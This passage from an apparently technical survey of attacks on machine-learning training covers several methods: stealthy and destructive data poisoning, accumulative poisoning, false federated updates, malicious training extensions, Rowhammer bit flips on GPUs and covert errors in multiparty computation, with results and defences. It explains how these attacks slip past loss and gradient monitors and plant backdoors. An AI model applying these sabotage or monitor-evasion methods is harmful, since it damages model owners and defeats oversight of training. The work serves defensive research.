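*Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) estimates the total harm to a model's owner as roughly $\Delta \times t$, where $\Delta$ is the number of accuracy points lost and $t$ is how long the loss lasts. A larger loss gives the owner more reason to investigate and so tends to shorten $t$, which means the attacker has to weigh size against duration. A ten-point loss that the owner repairs in two days adds up to 20 point-days, while a two-point loss that lasts two months adds up to 120. The formula leaves out the cost of recovery and treats every day and every point as equally harmful. Zahálka acknowledges the second simplification, since an online shop loses far more from a bad recommendation system in the holiday season.

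Trainwreck changes the training images so slightly that a person is unlikely to notice, and makes each category more like the one it already most resembles. The labels and the number of images stay the same. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of network the owner will train. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images after the attacker altered every training image.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, poisoned | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, poisoned |
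|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2, trained from scratch | 89.6% | 11.5% | 68.8% | 1.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained from scratch | 88.1% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 1.4% |
| Vision transformer, last layer only | 98.0% | 96.0% | 85.6% | 77.9% |

The two networks trained from scratch did barely better than random guessing. The transformer had already learned from a large collection of clean images, and the owner trained only its last layer on the poisoned images, so the attack could affect much less of the model. Its two-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be mistaken for the result of poorly chosen settings, but by the thresholds in the previous section, an owner with an untampered run for comparison would probably notice it.

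Attackers can also control how much they damage networks trained from scratch by altering only some of the images. Altering less than half of the dataset had a limited effect, altering 50% to 80% had a moderate effect, and above 80% accuracy fell rapidly. A small, plausible loss of accuracy therefore still requires altering roughly half of the data, which few outside suppliers could do. Zahálka assumes an intruder who copies the whole dataset, alters it elsewhere and puts it back.

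Hashes stored out of the intruder's reach would reveal the replacement even if the changes are invisible to the eye, just as they reveal altered checkpoints. They don't help against a supplier who delivers images that are already poisoned, because the owner's hashes would be of the poisoned files and would match them.

Testing could miss the damage for a similar reason. Zahálka left the test images untouched, but an owner who tested the model on part of the poisoned collection might see normal accuracy, because those images would carry the same faint patterns as the training images. The owner would then discover the damage only when the model was used on clean images.

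Cruder tampering sometimes did more damage. When Zahálka swapped a quarter of the images between similar categories, the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 65.9%, 12 points lower than with Trainwreck. Trainwreck's invisible changes were too weak to affect a pretrained model much, while the swapped images trained its last layer on wrong labels. But anyone who browsed the files would see pictures in the wrong categories.

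### Priming a model for a sudden collapse

An attacker who can follow a training run in progress can combine slow damage with a visible collapse. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied models that learn continuously from new data, such as recommendation systems that update on users' feedback. Their attacker first prepares the model gradually, without lowering its accuracy much, and then ruins it in a single training step.

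The mathematics of one step explains how this is possible. Let $g$ be the gradient on the next training batch and $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on a set of held-back examples. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on the held-back examples is approximately

$$L_{\text{val}} - \eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g$$

In honest training, the two gradients mostly point the same way, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. During the quiet period, the attacker's examples steer the weights to a point where one particular batch's gradient points the opposite way, while the held-out loss stays within a tolerance the attacker sets. When that batch arrives, the ordinary update moves the model in a very harmful direction.

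Pang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after 20,000 steps of honest training. An ordinary poisoned batch lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1% in one step. In the accumulative version, accuracy was 82.1% at the end of the 1,000-step quiet period and fell to 27.7% in the next step. The batch that caused this collapse contained only unaltered images. The program limited the size of the gradients, which is a common safeguard, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

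An engineer looking for the cause would naturally start with the last batch and find nothing wrong with it. Restoring the latest checkpoint would not help if it was saved during the quiet period, because it would already contain the primed weights, and the same batch would ruin the model again if training resumed on the same data. The owner has to go back 1,000 steps, so one who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and keeps only the latest five would have no clean copy left.

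A primed checkpoint may still be usable. The weakness depends on a particular batch and on the exact weights, so further training on honest data might remove it if the owner skipped that batch. The owner could also test each update on a spare copy of the model before accepting it. A collapse of 54 points would be obvious there, and the ruined model would never reach customers. The attack is most dangerous to services that deploy every update immediately.

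Accuracy did fall by 1.3 points during the quiet period. An owner might notice this by comparing against a well-matched honest run, but a service that learns from live data rarely has one. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) looks for signs of the attack in how the model changes during training. This is sensible because the attack spreads its effect over many steps so that no single example needs a conspicuous change.

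The attacker in these experiments had a lot of control. Poisoned examples made up only 4.8% of the examples the model had seen, but the attacker could alter every example during the 1,000 quiet steps. The attacker also had to know the current weights and which batch would come last. Someone who poisons a dataset in advance knows neither, and ordinary shuffling would scatter the prepared examples. Federated learning is more exposed because the server sends the current model to its participants. Pang and colleagues note that a person can inspect a suspicious image but can learn little by looking at an update, which is a long list of numbers.

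### False updates that resemble honest ones

Even with robust aggregation, a group of dishonest participants can do harm by sending false updates that are no more unusual than honest ones.

Suppose the honest workers' values for one coordinate of the update follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a fifth of all workers are dishonest and send a value $0.5\sigma$ below the honest average. That value isn't suspicious, since 31% of honest workers send a lower one. A plain average would fall by $0.1\sigma$. The median would fall by $0.32\sigma$, more than three times as far, because it depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not how far away they are.

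Filters that compare whole updates do no better. If the dishonest workers shift every coordinate by $0.5\sigma$, their update is half as far from the honest average as a typical honest update, so a rule that discards the most distant updates discards honest ones first. The shift matters most late in training, when the noise in each worker's gradient is larger than the useful signal. If the correct value for a coordinate is $0.1\sigma$, the median gives $-0.22\sigma$, and the model moves in the wrong direction.

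In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) introduced attacks that make limited changes to many parameters. They reported that their method evaded every defence that existed at the time and could either disrupt training or plant a backdoor. In the attack described in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), a single participant tries to make the model misclassify chosen inputs while passing two checks by the server, one on the accuracy that each update produces and one on how far it lies from the other updates.

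The defences that *A Little Is Enough* defeated checked each round separately. A server that keeps records of past rounds would catch these attackers more easily if the same workers take part each round and hold similar data. Averaged over 100 rounds, reports that are always $0.5\sigma$ too low would stand out by five standard deviations.

### How many participants an attacker can control

In much of this research, the attacker controls a large share of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for the systems companies run. Leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were dishonest, and some defences assumed up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to reach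 25%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues repeated the attacks with far smaller shares of compromised phones and two kinds of attacker. The first can only feed mislabelled data to the phones' unmodified training program and cannot see the model. The second controls the program, sees the model and can send any update. The table gives the accuracy when the server averaged the updates with no defence.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% of participants | False updates from 0.01% of participants |
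|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These results show that plain averaging can produce a working model in practice despite dishonest participants, though earlier papers had claimed that even one would make this impossible. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust. That conclusion is fair for poisoned data, which lowered accuracy by at most two points, but generous for the last column, where one dishonest participant in 10,000 lowered it by 4 to 10 points. For an app with a billion installations, that share is 100,000 phones. Breaking into that many one by one would be hard, but an attacker could reach them by getting malicious code into a popular app.

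With a defence, either kind of attack reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were dishonest. Norm bounding, a very simple defence that shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, protected the model as well as far more elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute was also effective against poisoned data, because mislabelled examples do more harm in larger quantities.

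The share of dishonest participants matters so much because it limits how far they can shift the average update. Suppose no update may be longer than $\tau$, and honest updates partly cancel, leaving an average step of $0.1\tau$ in the right direction. If 1% of the participants in a round are dishonest, they can push back by at most $0.01\tau$, a tenth of that step. If 25% are dishonest, they can push back by up to $0.25\tau$, which is enough to reverse it.

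Sampling also helps the server, which requests updates from only some of the phones in each round. If it samples 50 phones and an attacker controls one in every 10,000, only about one round in 200 contains a false update, and the many rounds in between can repair the damage. But each phone takes part so rarely that the server can't build up a useful record of its behaviour.

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed new attacks stronger than the existing ones, and they adjusted the amount of mislabelled data or the length of the false updates to get past each defence. Their results are therefore more convincing than those from tests in which the attackers ignore the defence.

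A loss just below one point still matters for stealthy tampering, because an owner can miss it even with an honest run to compare. The study shows that a small group of dishonest participants can't wreck a well-defended model, but it doesn't rule out that they can keep the model slightly worse than it should be.

Like the regression filters, defensive aggregation rules can lower accuracy even when no one attacks, sometimes by more than an attack would. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants who held different kinds of images. Without an attack, plain averaging and norm bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, so an owner who adopted it would give up 2.4 points to prevent a data-poisoning attack that lowered accuracy by 1.5. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%.

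Federated learning among institutions such as banks and hospitals involves at most about a hundred participants. In experiments on this setting, poisoned data had no effect even on plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues also regard false updates as an unlikely threat here, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Their experiments can't test that judgement about behaviour. One dishonest insider at one of a hundred hospitals would control 1% of the updates in every round, while an attacker would need ten million phones to control the same share in Gboard.

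The share of devices an attacker can realistically control depends on the system. Phones belong to many different people, and breaking into 1% of them one by one would be a huge operation. Factory sensors may all share one flaw, which is why Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider shares above 20% plausible. Phones can also be compromised together, because an attacker who corrupts an app's official update controls every phone that installs it. If most of the model updates are then false, no aggregation rule can help.

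A similar disagreement exists over backdoors. *SoK* (2025), which benchmarks poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, cites a paper called *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* and another with the affirmative answer in its title. Attackers who plant backdoors also face a trade-off, which Lukas and Kerschbaum describe in *Pick your Poison* (2023). Using more poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to remove by repairing the model but easier to detect.

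### Applying the results to larger models

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers, and the neural network that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained on loan data had about 3,100 weights. The largest model was Zahálka's transformer, with about 300 million weights, and the poisoned images could influence only its last layer.

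A given percentage of the data is also harder to poison in a larger dataset. If a language model is trained on a trillion tokens, 3% is 30 billion tokens, or about 300,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. An outsider could hardly add that much text without anyone noticing. Targeting a single subject is more realistic. If a subject makes up 0.1% of the data, 3% of the text on that subject is 30 million tokens, or 300 books. Poisoning that much might weaken the model on that subject while barely changing its average score. None of the experiments above tested this on a large language model, so it isn't clear that 3% would do as much harm there as it did to a linear spam filter.

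The attackers' knowledge matters as much as the size of the model. The filters that Koh and colleagues tested stopped only attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so BayesClean's results may be too optimistic. Other assumptions exaggerate the danger, because many of these attackers could see the clean training data, and some could also see the test set or the current weights. An outsider who plants examples on the internet can't see any of these, but an insider often can, and may also be able to change the training program itself.

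## Experiments with attackers inside the training process

An attacker whose code runs inside the training program can change gradients and weights directly, without having to get anything past a data filter. Rahaman and colleagues built a malicious extension with this kind of access and used it for both stealthy and destructive tampering, which makes their experiment the most informative of its kind.

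### One extension, two kinds of damage

The extension starts adding gradient noise only once the gradients have shrunk, which suggests that the model is close to its final state. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the noise began about 86% of the way through training. The destructive version reverses the signs of 25 weights, and its list of those weights takes up 200 bytes.

The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the honest runs after the ± sign.

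| Dataset and network | Honest accuracy in the stealthy test | Points lost to gradient noise | Accuracy before the sign changes | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1 | 87.1% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.4% ± 0.1 | 0.3 | 87.6% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.8% ± 0.1 | 2.5 | 91.2% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.8% ± 0.1 | 1.8 | 61.1% | 19.1% |
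| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.1% ± 0.3 | 2.3 | 61.1% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 70.8% ± 0.4 | 2.9 | 65.7% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.8% ± 0.2 | 0.8 | 82.2% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.6% ± 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 67.2% ± 0.4 | 1.5 | 85.1% | 17.8% |

The starting accuracies differ because Rahaman and colleagues trained separate models for the two tests. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned pretrained networks in both tests. The destructive test used five passes through the training data. The stealthy test used 30 or 60, and its training data were 80% of ImageNet's validation images. The ImageNet rows therefore don't show how the noise would affect a full training run.

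Access to training made the destructive attack more dependable. An earlier method, which chooses which weights to attack from a single calculation at the moment of attack, reduced the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy to 50.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs. The extension, which tracked the gradients over several passes, reduced it to 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

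A cryptographic hash changes if even one bit of the weights does, although Rahaman and colleagues expect changes to so few weights to escape integrity checks. Hashing the model file would still miss the attack, because the extension alters the weights after the program has loaded them into memory. But a finished model's weights shouldn't change while it is in use, so an owner could detect the damage by periodically hashing them in memory.

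### Whether the small losses look like chance

The CIFAR-100 ResNets lost too much accuracy for it to pass as run-to-run variation, and so did most of the other networks. Seven of the nine drops are more than twice the standard deviation of the honest runs. The other two, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, are no larger than the standard deviation.

A threshold of twice the standard deviation is lenient, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Under the stricter rule worked out earlier, an owner who knew the spread and had one honest run for comparison could reliably notice six of the nine. An owner who had to estimate the spread from three honest runs could reliably notice four. Rahaman and colleagues concede that a controlled comparison would expose the loss, so the attack depends on the owner not having one.

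They also conclude that deeper ResNets resist the noise better, which their results don't support. ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets and less only on ImageNet. The noise was also set stronger for ResNet-50 on the CIFAR datasets and weaker on ImageNet, which could explain the whole pattern. These differences in settings raise a further doubt, because the attacker in this test supposedly knows neither the network's design nor its test accuracy, and so would have trouble choosing a strength that lowers accuracy by two points rather than none or twenty.

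The noise may be easier to detect in the gradients than in the accuracy. The extension scales the noise to the natural spread of the gradient's entries, then multiplies it by a large factor. By the published formula, the noise started at more than ten times that spread in eight of the nine pairs. A monitor that measured the gradient afterwards would record a more than tenfold jump in its length, and ByteRobust's alarm, described earlier, goes off at a fivefold rise. A monitor that measured the gradient before the extension changed it would not detect the noise.

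Rahaman and colleagues tested a detector that used summaries of the network's activations (the values passed between its layers) and of its timing, but it did no better than guessing. Tools that inspect the structure of the exported model also failed, because the extension leaves that structure unchanged. For future work, Rahaman and colleagues propose adding a trusted layer that limits what each extension may write, measuring energy use and data traffic from outside the program, and recomputing sampled steps with independent software.

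Recomputation looks the most promising of these against the noise. On CIFAR-100, the noise affected the last 28 of 200 passes for both ResNets, or about 11,000 steps. An owner who recomputed 1% of all steps would check about 110 of the affected ones, and each recomputed result would differ from the original by far more than rounding error.

### Why later training does not repair the damage

Training corrects many disturbances by itself, because the gradient pulls displaced weights back. How fast it does so depends on the learning rate. In the valley pictured earlier, with curvature $\mu$, each honest step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\mu$. After $n$ steps, the fraction of the displacement that remains is

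$$(1-\eta\mu)^n \approx e^{-\eta\mu n}$$

In a fairly flat direction with $\mu = 0.01$, 10,000 honest steps early in training, at a learning rate of 0.1, remove practically all of a disturbance. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end so that the model can settle. At 0.001, the same number of steps removes only about a tenth of the disturbance. In the experiments, the noise also continued until the last step, which left no honest steps for recovery.

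A low learning rate also weakens the effect of each addition of noise, which probably explains why the noise had to be so much larger than the gradient. A late attack does more lasting damage per unit of displacement, but it needs a stronger and more visible disturbance to produce that displacement.

Rahaman and colleagues call the loss irreversible, which is true within the same run, but an owner who discovered the extension could return to a checkpoint from before the noise began. For the CIFAR-100 ResNets, that would mean repeating 14% of the training.

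### Harm from the order of the data

The batch-order attacks described at the start differ in timing. Shumailov and colleagues found that even one maliciously ordered pass through the training data could slow learning or undo earlier progress.

A model with a single weight shows how. Suppose it has to learn the average of 1,000 examples, half of them +1 and half −1, and each step moves the weight 1% of the way towards the next example. If the examples are shuffled, the weight ends close to the correct value of zero, typically within 0.07. If the same examples arrive with all the −1s first, it ends at 0.99, because the second half of the data has almost erased the effect of the first.

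If each step moves the weight only 0.01% of the way, the sorted order leaves it at 0.002, which is harmless. Reordering therefore does the most damage while the learning rate is high, but honest passes can also repair the damage quickly then. The damage lasts longest if it happens just before the learning rate falls, so checking the order matters most at that point.

The check takes little compute. If the owner commits to a random seed before training, a separate machine can work out which examples each batch should contain and compare them with the log. The log has to come from a part of the system that the attacker doesn't control. A replay that uses the recorded order without checking it would reproduce the harm and find no discrepancy.

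### What one changed bit can do

Some attackers can't run code inside the training program and can only corrupt its memory, often one bit at a time. The effect of a changed bit depends on how the computer stores numbers. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits of a number $m$ between 1 and 2. The stored value is

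$$\pm\, m \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

The weight 0.15625 equals $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$, so its exponent field holds 124, or 01111100 in binary. Changing the first of these eight digits adds 128 to the exponent and multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$.

| Bit changed | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the mantissa | 0.156250015 |
| First bit of the mantissa | 0.21875 |
| Sign | −0.15625 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 0.3125 |
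| First bit of the exponent | about $5.3 \times 10^{37}$ |

A weight of that size dominates its neuron's sum, and the error spreads through the later layers. The 16-bit format FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the same change would turn 0.15625 into 10,240, which is still far larger than ordinary weights.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common such fatal bits are in 19 trained image classifiers. They counted a weight as vulnerable if changing one of its bits cut accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In most of the models, between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable. The damage came almost entirely from changes to exponent bits, and in the models where they compared directions, only changes from 0 to 1 caused it. Ordinary weights are small, so their first exponent bit is 0, and changing it to 1 makes them huge. Changing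 an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only makes a weight smaller.

Roughly half of the weights are not vulnerable because these networks use an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, which stops most huge negative numbers from spreading. When Hong and colleagues switched one small network to a function that lets negative values through, 99% of its weights became vulnerable.

A single sign change never did severe damage in their tests. Rahaman and colleagues severely damaged models with sign changes alone, but they changed 25 weights at once and chose them for their influence, so the results are compatible. When the language model BERT classified texts as positive or negative, 25 sign changes lowered its accuracy from 93.1% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing. Changing exponent bits in six weights lowered it to 34.9%.

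Changing a random bit of a model's weights usually does either severe damage or almost none. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Hong and colleagues estimate that the chance of severe damage is at least 1.3%. An attacker who knows the weights and can choose which bit to change could aim for a moderate loss of accuracy instead. Hong and colleagues also found bits that, when changed, made a model misclassify one chosen image while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%, so a memory attack can be stealthy if the attacker has enough control.

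They tested two defences. Limiting each neuron's output reduced the vulnerable share of AlexNet's weights from 47% to 3%, but also reduced accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. When they set each layer's limit from its ordinary values, accuracy stayed the same and 5% of the weights remained vulnerable. The other defence stores weights as 8-bit integers, so that flipping one bit changes a weight by at most half of its range. This left no vulnerable weights in a small digit classifier and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. They didn't test it on a large network.

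### From simulated memory faults to real graphics processors

To estimate whether an attacker could cause such changes in practice, Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer attacks using records of bit flips from 12 memory set-ups. The simulated attacker shared a physical machine with the victim's VGG-16 model and could not choose which of the victim's bits flipped. Of the 25 attempts per set-up, an average of 15.6 did severe damage, but the number ranged from one to 24. Only six of the 300 attempts crashed the program.

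Those records came from ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack produced only eight flips across four memory banks, but flipping just the first exponent bit of one FP16 weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80% in five ImageNet models.

Both studies attacked finished models rather than training runs. A changed weight in a finished model stays as it is until someone reloads the file, but during training the next update starts from the corrupted weight. A value near $10^{37}$ would quickly make the loss meaningless and alert the owner, while a change in the last bits of the mantissa would disappear among ordinary rounding errors.

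The 2025 attack also required the owner to have switched off error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these processors, it is thought to use eight extra bits for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a group flips, the hardware corrects it and adds one to a counter. If two flip, the hardware detects the error but can't correct it, so it stops the running programs, and the processor needs a reset. Three or more flips can cause a wrong correction, and the program then continues with false data. Owners may switch the protection off because it takes up memory and can slow the processor.

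Lin, Qu and colleagues showed in *GPUThor* (2026) that error correction isn't sufficient protection. On four NVIDIA models with error correction off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiments. These included 387 double flips and two triple flips within a single protected group. With error correction on, an A6000 averaged one uncorrectable error an hour.

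Error correction therefore mostly turns hidden corruption in training into crashes. Recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so a job that crashes after every hour of work could lose a quarter of its time, as well as the work since its last checkpoint. Causing these crashes is destructive tampering, and it leaves evidence. The tests without error correction produced nearly 500 flips for every double flip, so the counter of corrected errors would probably climb long before the first crash. The hardware also flags a processor as defective after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank.

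Silent damage is still possible with error correction on. Lin and colleagues observed triple flips that the hardware failed to catch. They also found that after the hardware detects a double flip, about ten milliseconds pass before the shutdown, during which a program can still use the false data. They exploited these weaknesses to gain administrator rights on the machine. Three other recent attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had already provided such rights on machines without error correction. Administrator rights matter more for stealthy tampering than the flips do, because an administrator can alter the training program or its checkpoints at will.

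For these attacks, the attacker must run a program on the same processor as the victim's data, or at least on the same machine. The attacks also work on GDDR6, a type of memory found in workstation cards. Processors built for large training runs, such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, use a different type called HBM, and large runs usually don't share their machines with other jobs. The threat is more immediate for smaller jobs on shared cloud hardware.

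### Errors that nobody is able to look for

Hospitals or banks may want to train a model on their combined records without showing each other the data. Secure multiparty computation makes this possible by splitting every number into shares. Three servers might hold 12, −8 and 3, which add up to the secret value 7, but no server can work out the secret value from its own share. To add two secret numbers, each server adds its own shares. To multiply them, the servers must exchange messages, and a dishonest server can use those messages to add an error.

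Many practical systems have only passive security, which protects the data as long as every server follows the rules. People often defend this choice by arguing that cheating would spoil the model and damage the cheater's reputation. Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025) tested that argument in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*. Their attacker can turn the product $x \times y$ into $x \times y + \epsilon$, but has to choose $\epsilon$ without seeing $x$ or $y$. Since most entries of a gradient are calculated by multiplication, the attacker can add a fixed amount to the gradient at every step, like the steady bias in the mathematical limits described earlier.

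The usual monitors don't work here because the system hides the loss and the gradients from everyone. A reference run is also hard to obtain, because no participant has the combined data. The group would have to repeat the joint training, and the same server could cheat again. The only remaining evidence is the accuracy of the finished model.

A fixed push lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 83.6% to 71.7% on small images of clothing, and from 60.5% to 56.5% on hospital records. Jagielski and colleagues note that a push of a different size would change the drop in accuracy. Planting a backdoor in the same type of classifier lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point on either dataset, and the backdoor worked at least 99.9% of the time.

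In another experiment, five US states contributed 1,000 census records each, and the attacker distorted the training signal from the Californian records. The accuracy of a small neural network fell from 72.4% to 65.2% on Californian records and from 73.7% to 71.0% on the others. Someone who checked only the average over the five states would see a drop of 3.6 points, half the drop on Californian records.

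An attacker who instead wants the training data can use the same access to destroy the model openly. Jagielski and colleagues recovered nearly exact copies of training images by overwriting the model's weights with one greatly enlarged gradient. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the victims would certainly notice, but an attacker might accept that if the data were valuable enough.

Jagielski and colleagues ran all of these attacks on small models in a simulator that used ordinary, unencrypted arithmetic. They tested no defences but proposed several. Protocols with active security, which hold even when a server breaks the rules, would stop all the attacks but take longer to run. A faster option is to protect only the step that turns the model's outputs into probabilities. This step takes less than 1% of the computing time in one existing system. Protecting it would prevent the attack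 on California's records but not the fixed push.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest countering the fixed push by checking a random fraction of the multiplications, which would catch an attacker in the same way as replaying a random sample of segments. Their backdoor attack on the clothing images altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking one in 50,000 would give the attacker less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping. Nobody yet knows how to build such a check without either losing the savings or revealing in advance which multiplications it will cover. Jagielski and colleagues also think that attackers could succeed with far fewer errors. An attack that altered only 15,000 multiplications would have a 74% chance of escaping the same check.

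## Studies of accidental hardware corruption

A defective chip also corrupts training from the inside, but nobody designed its errors to do harm or escape notice. Studies of such chips therefore suggest what ordinary monitors miss. Unlike a defect, an attacker can choose where and when errors occur and in which direction they push. Errors in random directions mostly cancel out over a long run, but an attacker can make them all push the same way, so accidents probably understate what deliberate errors of the same size could do.

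### Training on defective machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they failed its tests. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained identical models on both at once. The software fixed the order of every calculation, so healthy servers produced identical results and any difference had to come from the defect.

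The researchers overwrote each faulty result with the healthy one before the next computation began, so that they could measure errors in single computations. Errors occurred on 12 of the 15 nodes. On ten of those, fewer than two values in 10,000 were wrong on average, while on the worst node 2.9% of the values in one part of the model were wrong. Some errors were more than a thousand times the correct value. Errors often came in bursts, with long stretches of correct computation in between.

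Next, they let errors build up within one training step, then reset the weights. On the worst node, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the true gradient's length. An error of that size lengthens the gradient by 0.13% if it is at right angles to the gradient, and by at most 5.1% if it points in the same direction. ByteRobust's alarm, which is triggered by a fivefold rise, would not go off.

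Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over a period of training. The loss curves stayed almost identical to those from healthy hardware, while the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy ones. One node worked perfectly for 450 steps before its model began to drift too. The drift was similarly fast on most nodes, although some made errors far more often than others. They conclude that the fault only starts the divergence, which then grows because training is sensitive to small changes. This fits the earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can lead to a quite different network, so a difference in weights alone is not evidence of damage.

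To test whether faulty hardware made models worse, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty nodes performed about as well as the one trained on a healthy node. On mathematics questions, the healthy node's model scored 37.2%, and models from faulty nodes scored between 34.5% and 38.2%. Training on a faulty node changed up to 42% of the answers, but training on healthy hardware with the data in a new order changed 57%. These results would have given a model's owner little reason to suspect the hardware.

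The one exception was a reading-comprehension task, where the loss spiked on three of the faulty nodes. The models on two of them had time to recover and finished at 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.8% on healthy hardware. On the third, the spike came near the end of training, and the model finished with an accuracy of zero. An attacker could deliberately time a spike this late.

The measured error rates are probably too low, because stopping to compare results reduced the load on the chips, and lighter loads trigger fewer errors. One node rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every computation, but it produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared only once per step.

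In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, three of the same researchers (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) studied which kinds of training suffer most. They trained a language model on 12 faulty nodes. At a low learning rate, the worst node finished with a loss 0.17% above the healthy result. At ten times that rate, one run diverged, and the researchers counted five nodes as clearly worse. The higher rate also gave a lower loss on healthy hardware (2.61 versus 2.67), so an owner has a good reason to choose it even though it leaves the run more exposed to corruption.

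Most of that harm arose early. When Pei and colleagues kept the high learning rate but started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst node finished only 0.05% above the healthy result. This is consistent with the earlier point that late damage lasts longest, which concerns a different kind of damage. An early fault can make an unstable run diverge, which the owner will see, whereas damage from a late fault persists because too few training steps remain to repair it.

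A machine that passes a test with a small model may still fail on a large one. One node made no errors with the standard model, but with a much wider model its gradients exploded and the run ended in invalid values. Even with the invalid steps skipped, training diverged after 1,500 steps.

### Disturbances that fade and disturbances that last

Researchers can't control where an error occurs on a defective node, so Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected artificial errors into two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. In each run they chose one component of the model, picked 100,000 of the values it produced on one worker, and flipped four random bits in each value. They did this at 1% of the training steps, or about eight or ten steps per run. The errors affected only that calculation, leaving the stored weights and optimizer state unchanged until the next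 update.

They compared the loss $L$ of each faulty run with that of a clean run that started from the same checkpoint, using two measures:

$$D_{\text{peak}} = \max_t\,\bigl[L_{\text{fault}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t)\bigr], \qquad D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T) - L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

Here $t$ runs from the first faulty step to the last step of training, $T$. The peak deviation is roughly what a loss alarm could detect, and the final deviation is the damage that remains. Xia and colleagues divided each by the largest corresponding difference between clean runs, so a result above 1 means the deviation was larger than any they saw without faults.

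Errors in the queries and keys of the attention mechanism disturbed the loss only modestly when they occurred but left the largest final deviations. Errors in the values, or in the layers that process each word separately, caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly erased.

Attention explains much of this. For each word (strictly, each token), the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the word's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each word it may look at, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values $v_j$:

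$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Suppose two words have the values 1 and 3 and the weights 0.9 and 0.1, so that the output is 1.2. If an error makes the second word's score enormous, the weights become 0 and 1 and the output becomes 3. This is the wrong answer, but an unremarkable number. If the error instead turns the first value into a million, the output is about 900,000, and every later layer receives it. A finite error in a query or key, however large, can only make the model average the wrong words, because the weights still add up to 1.

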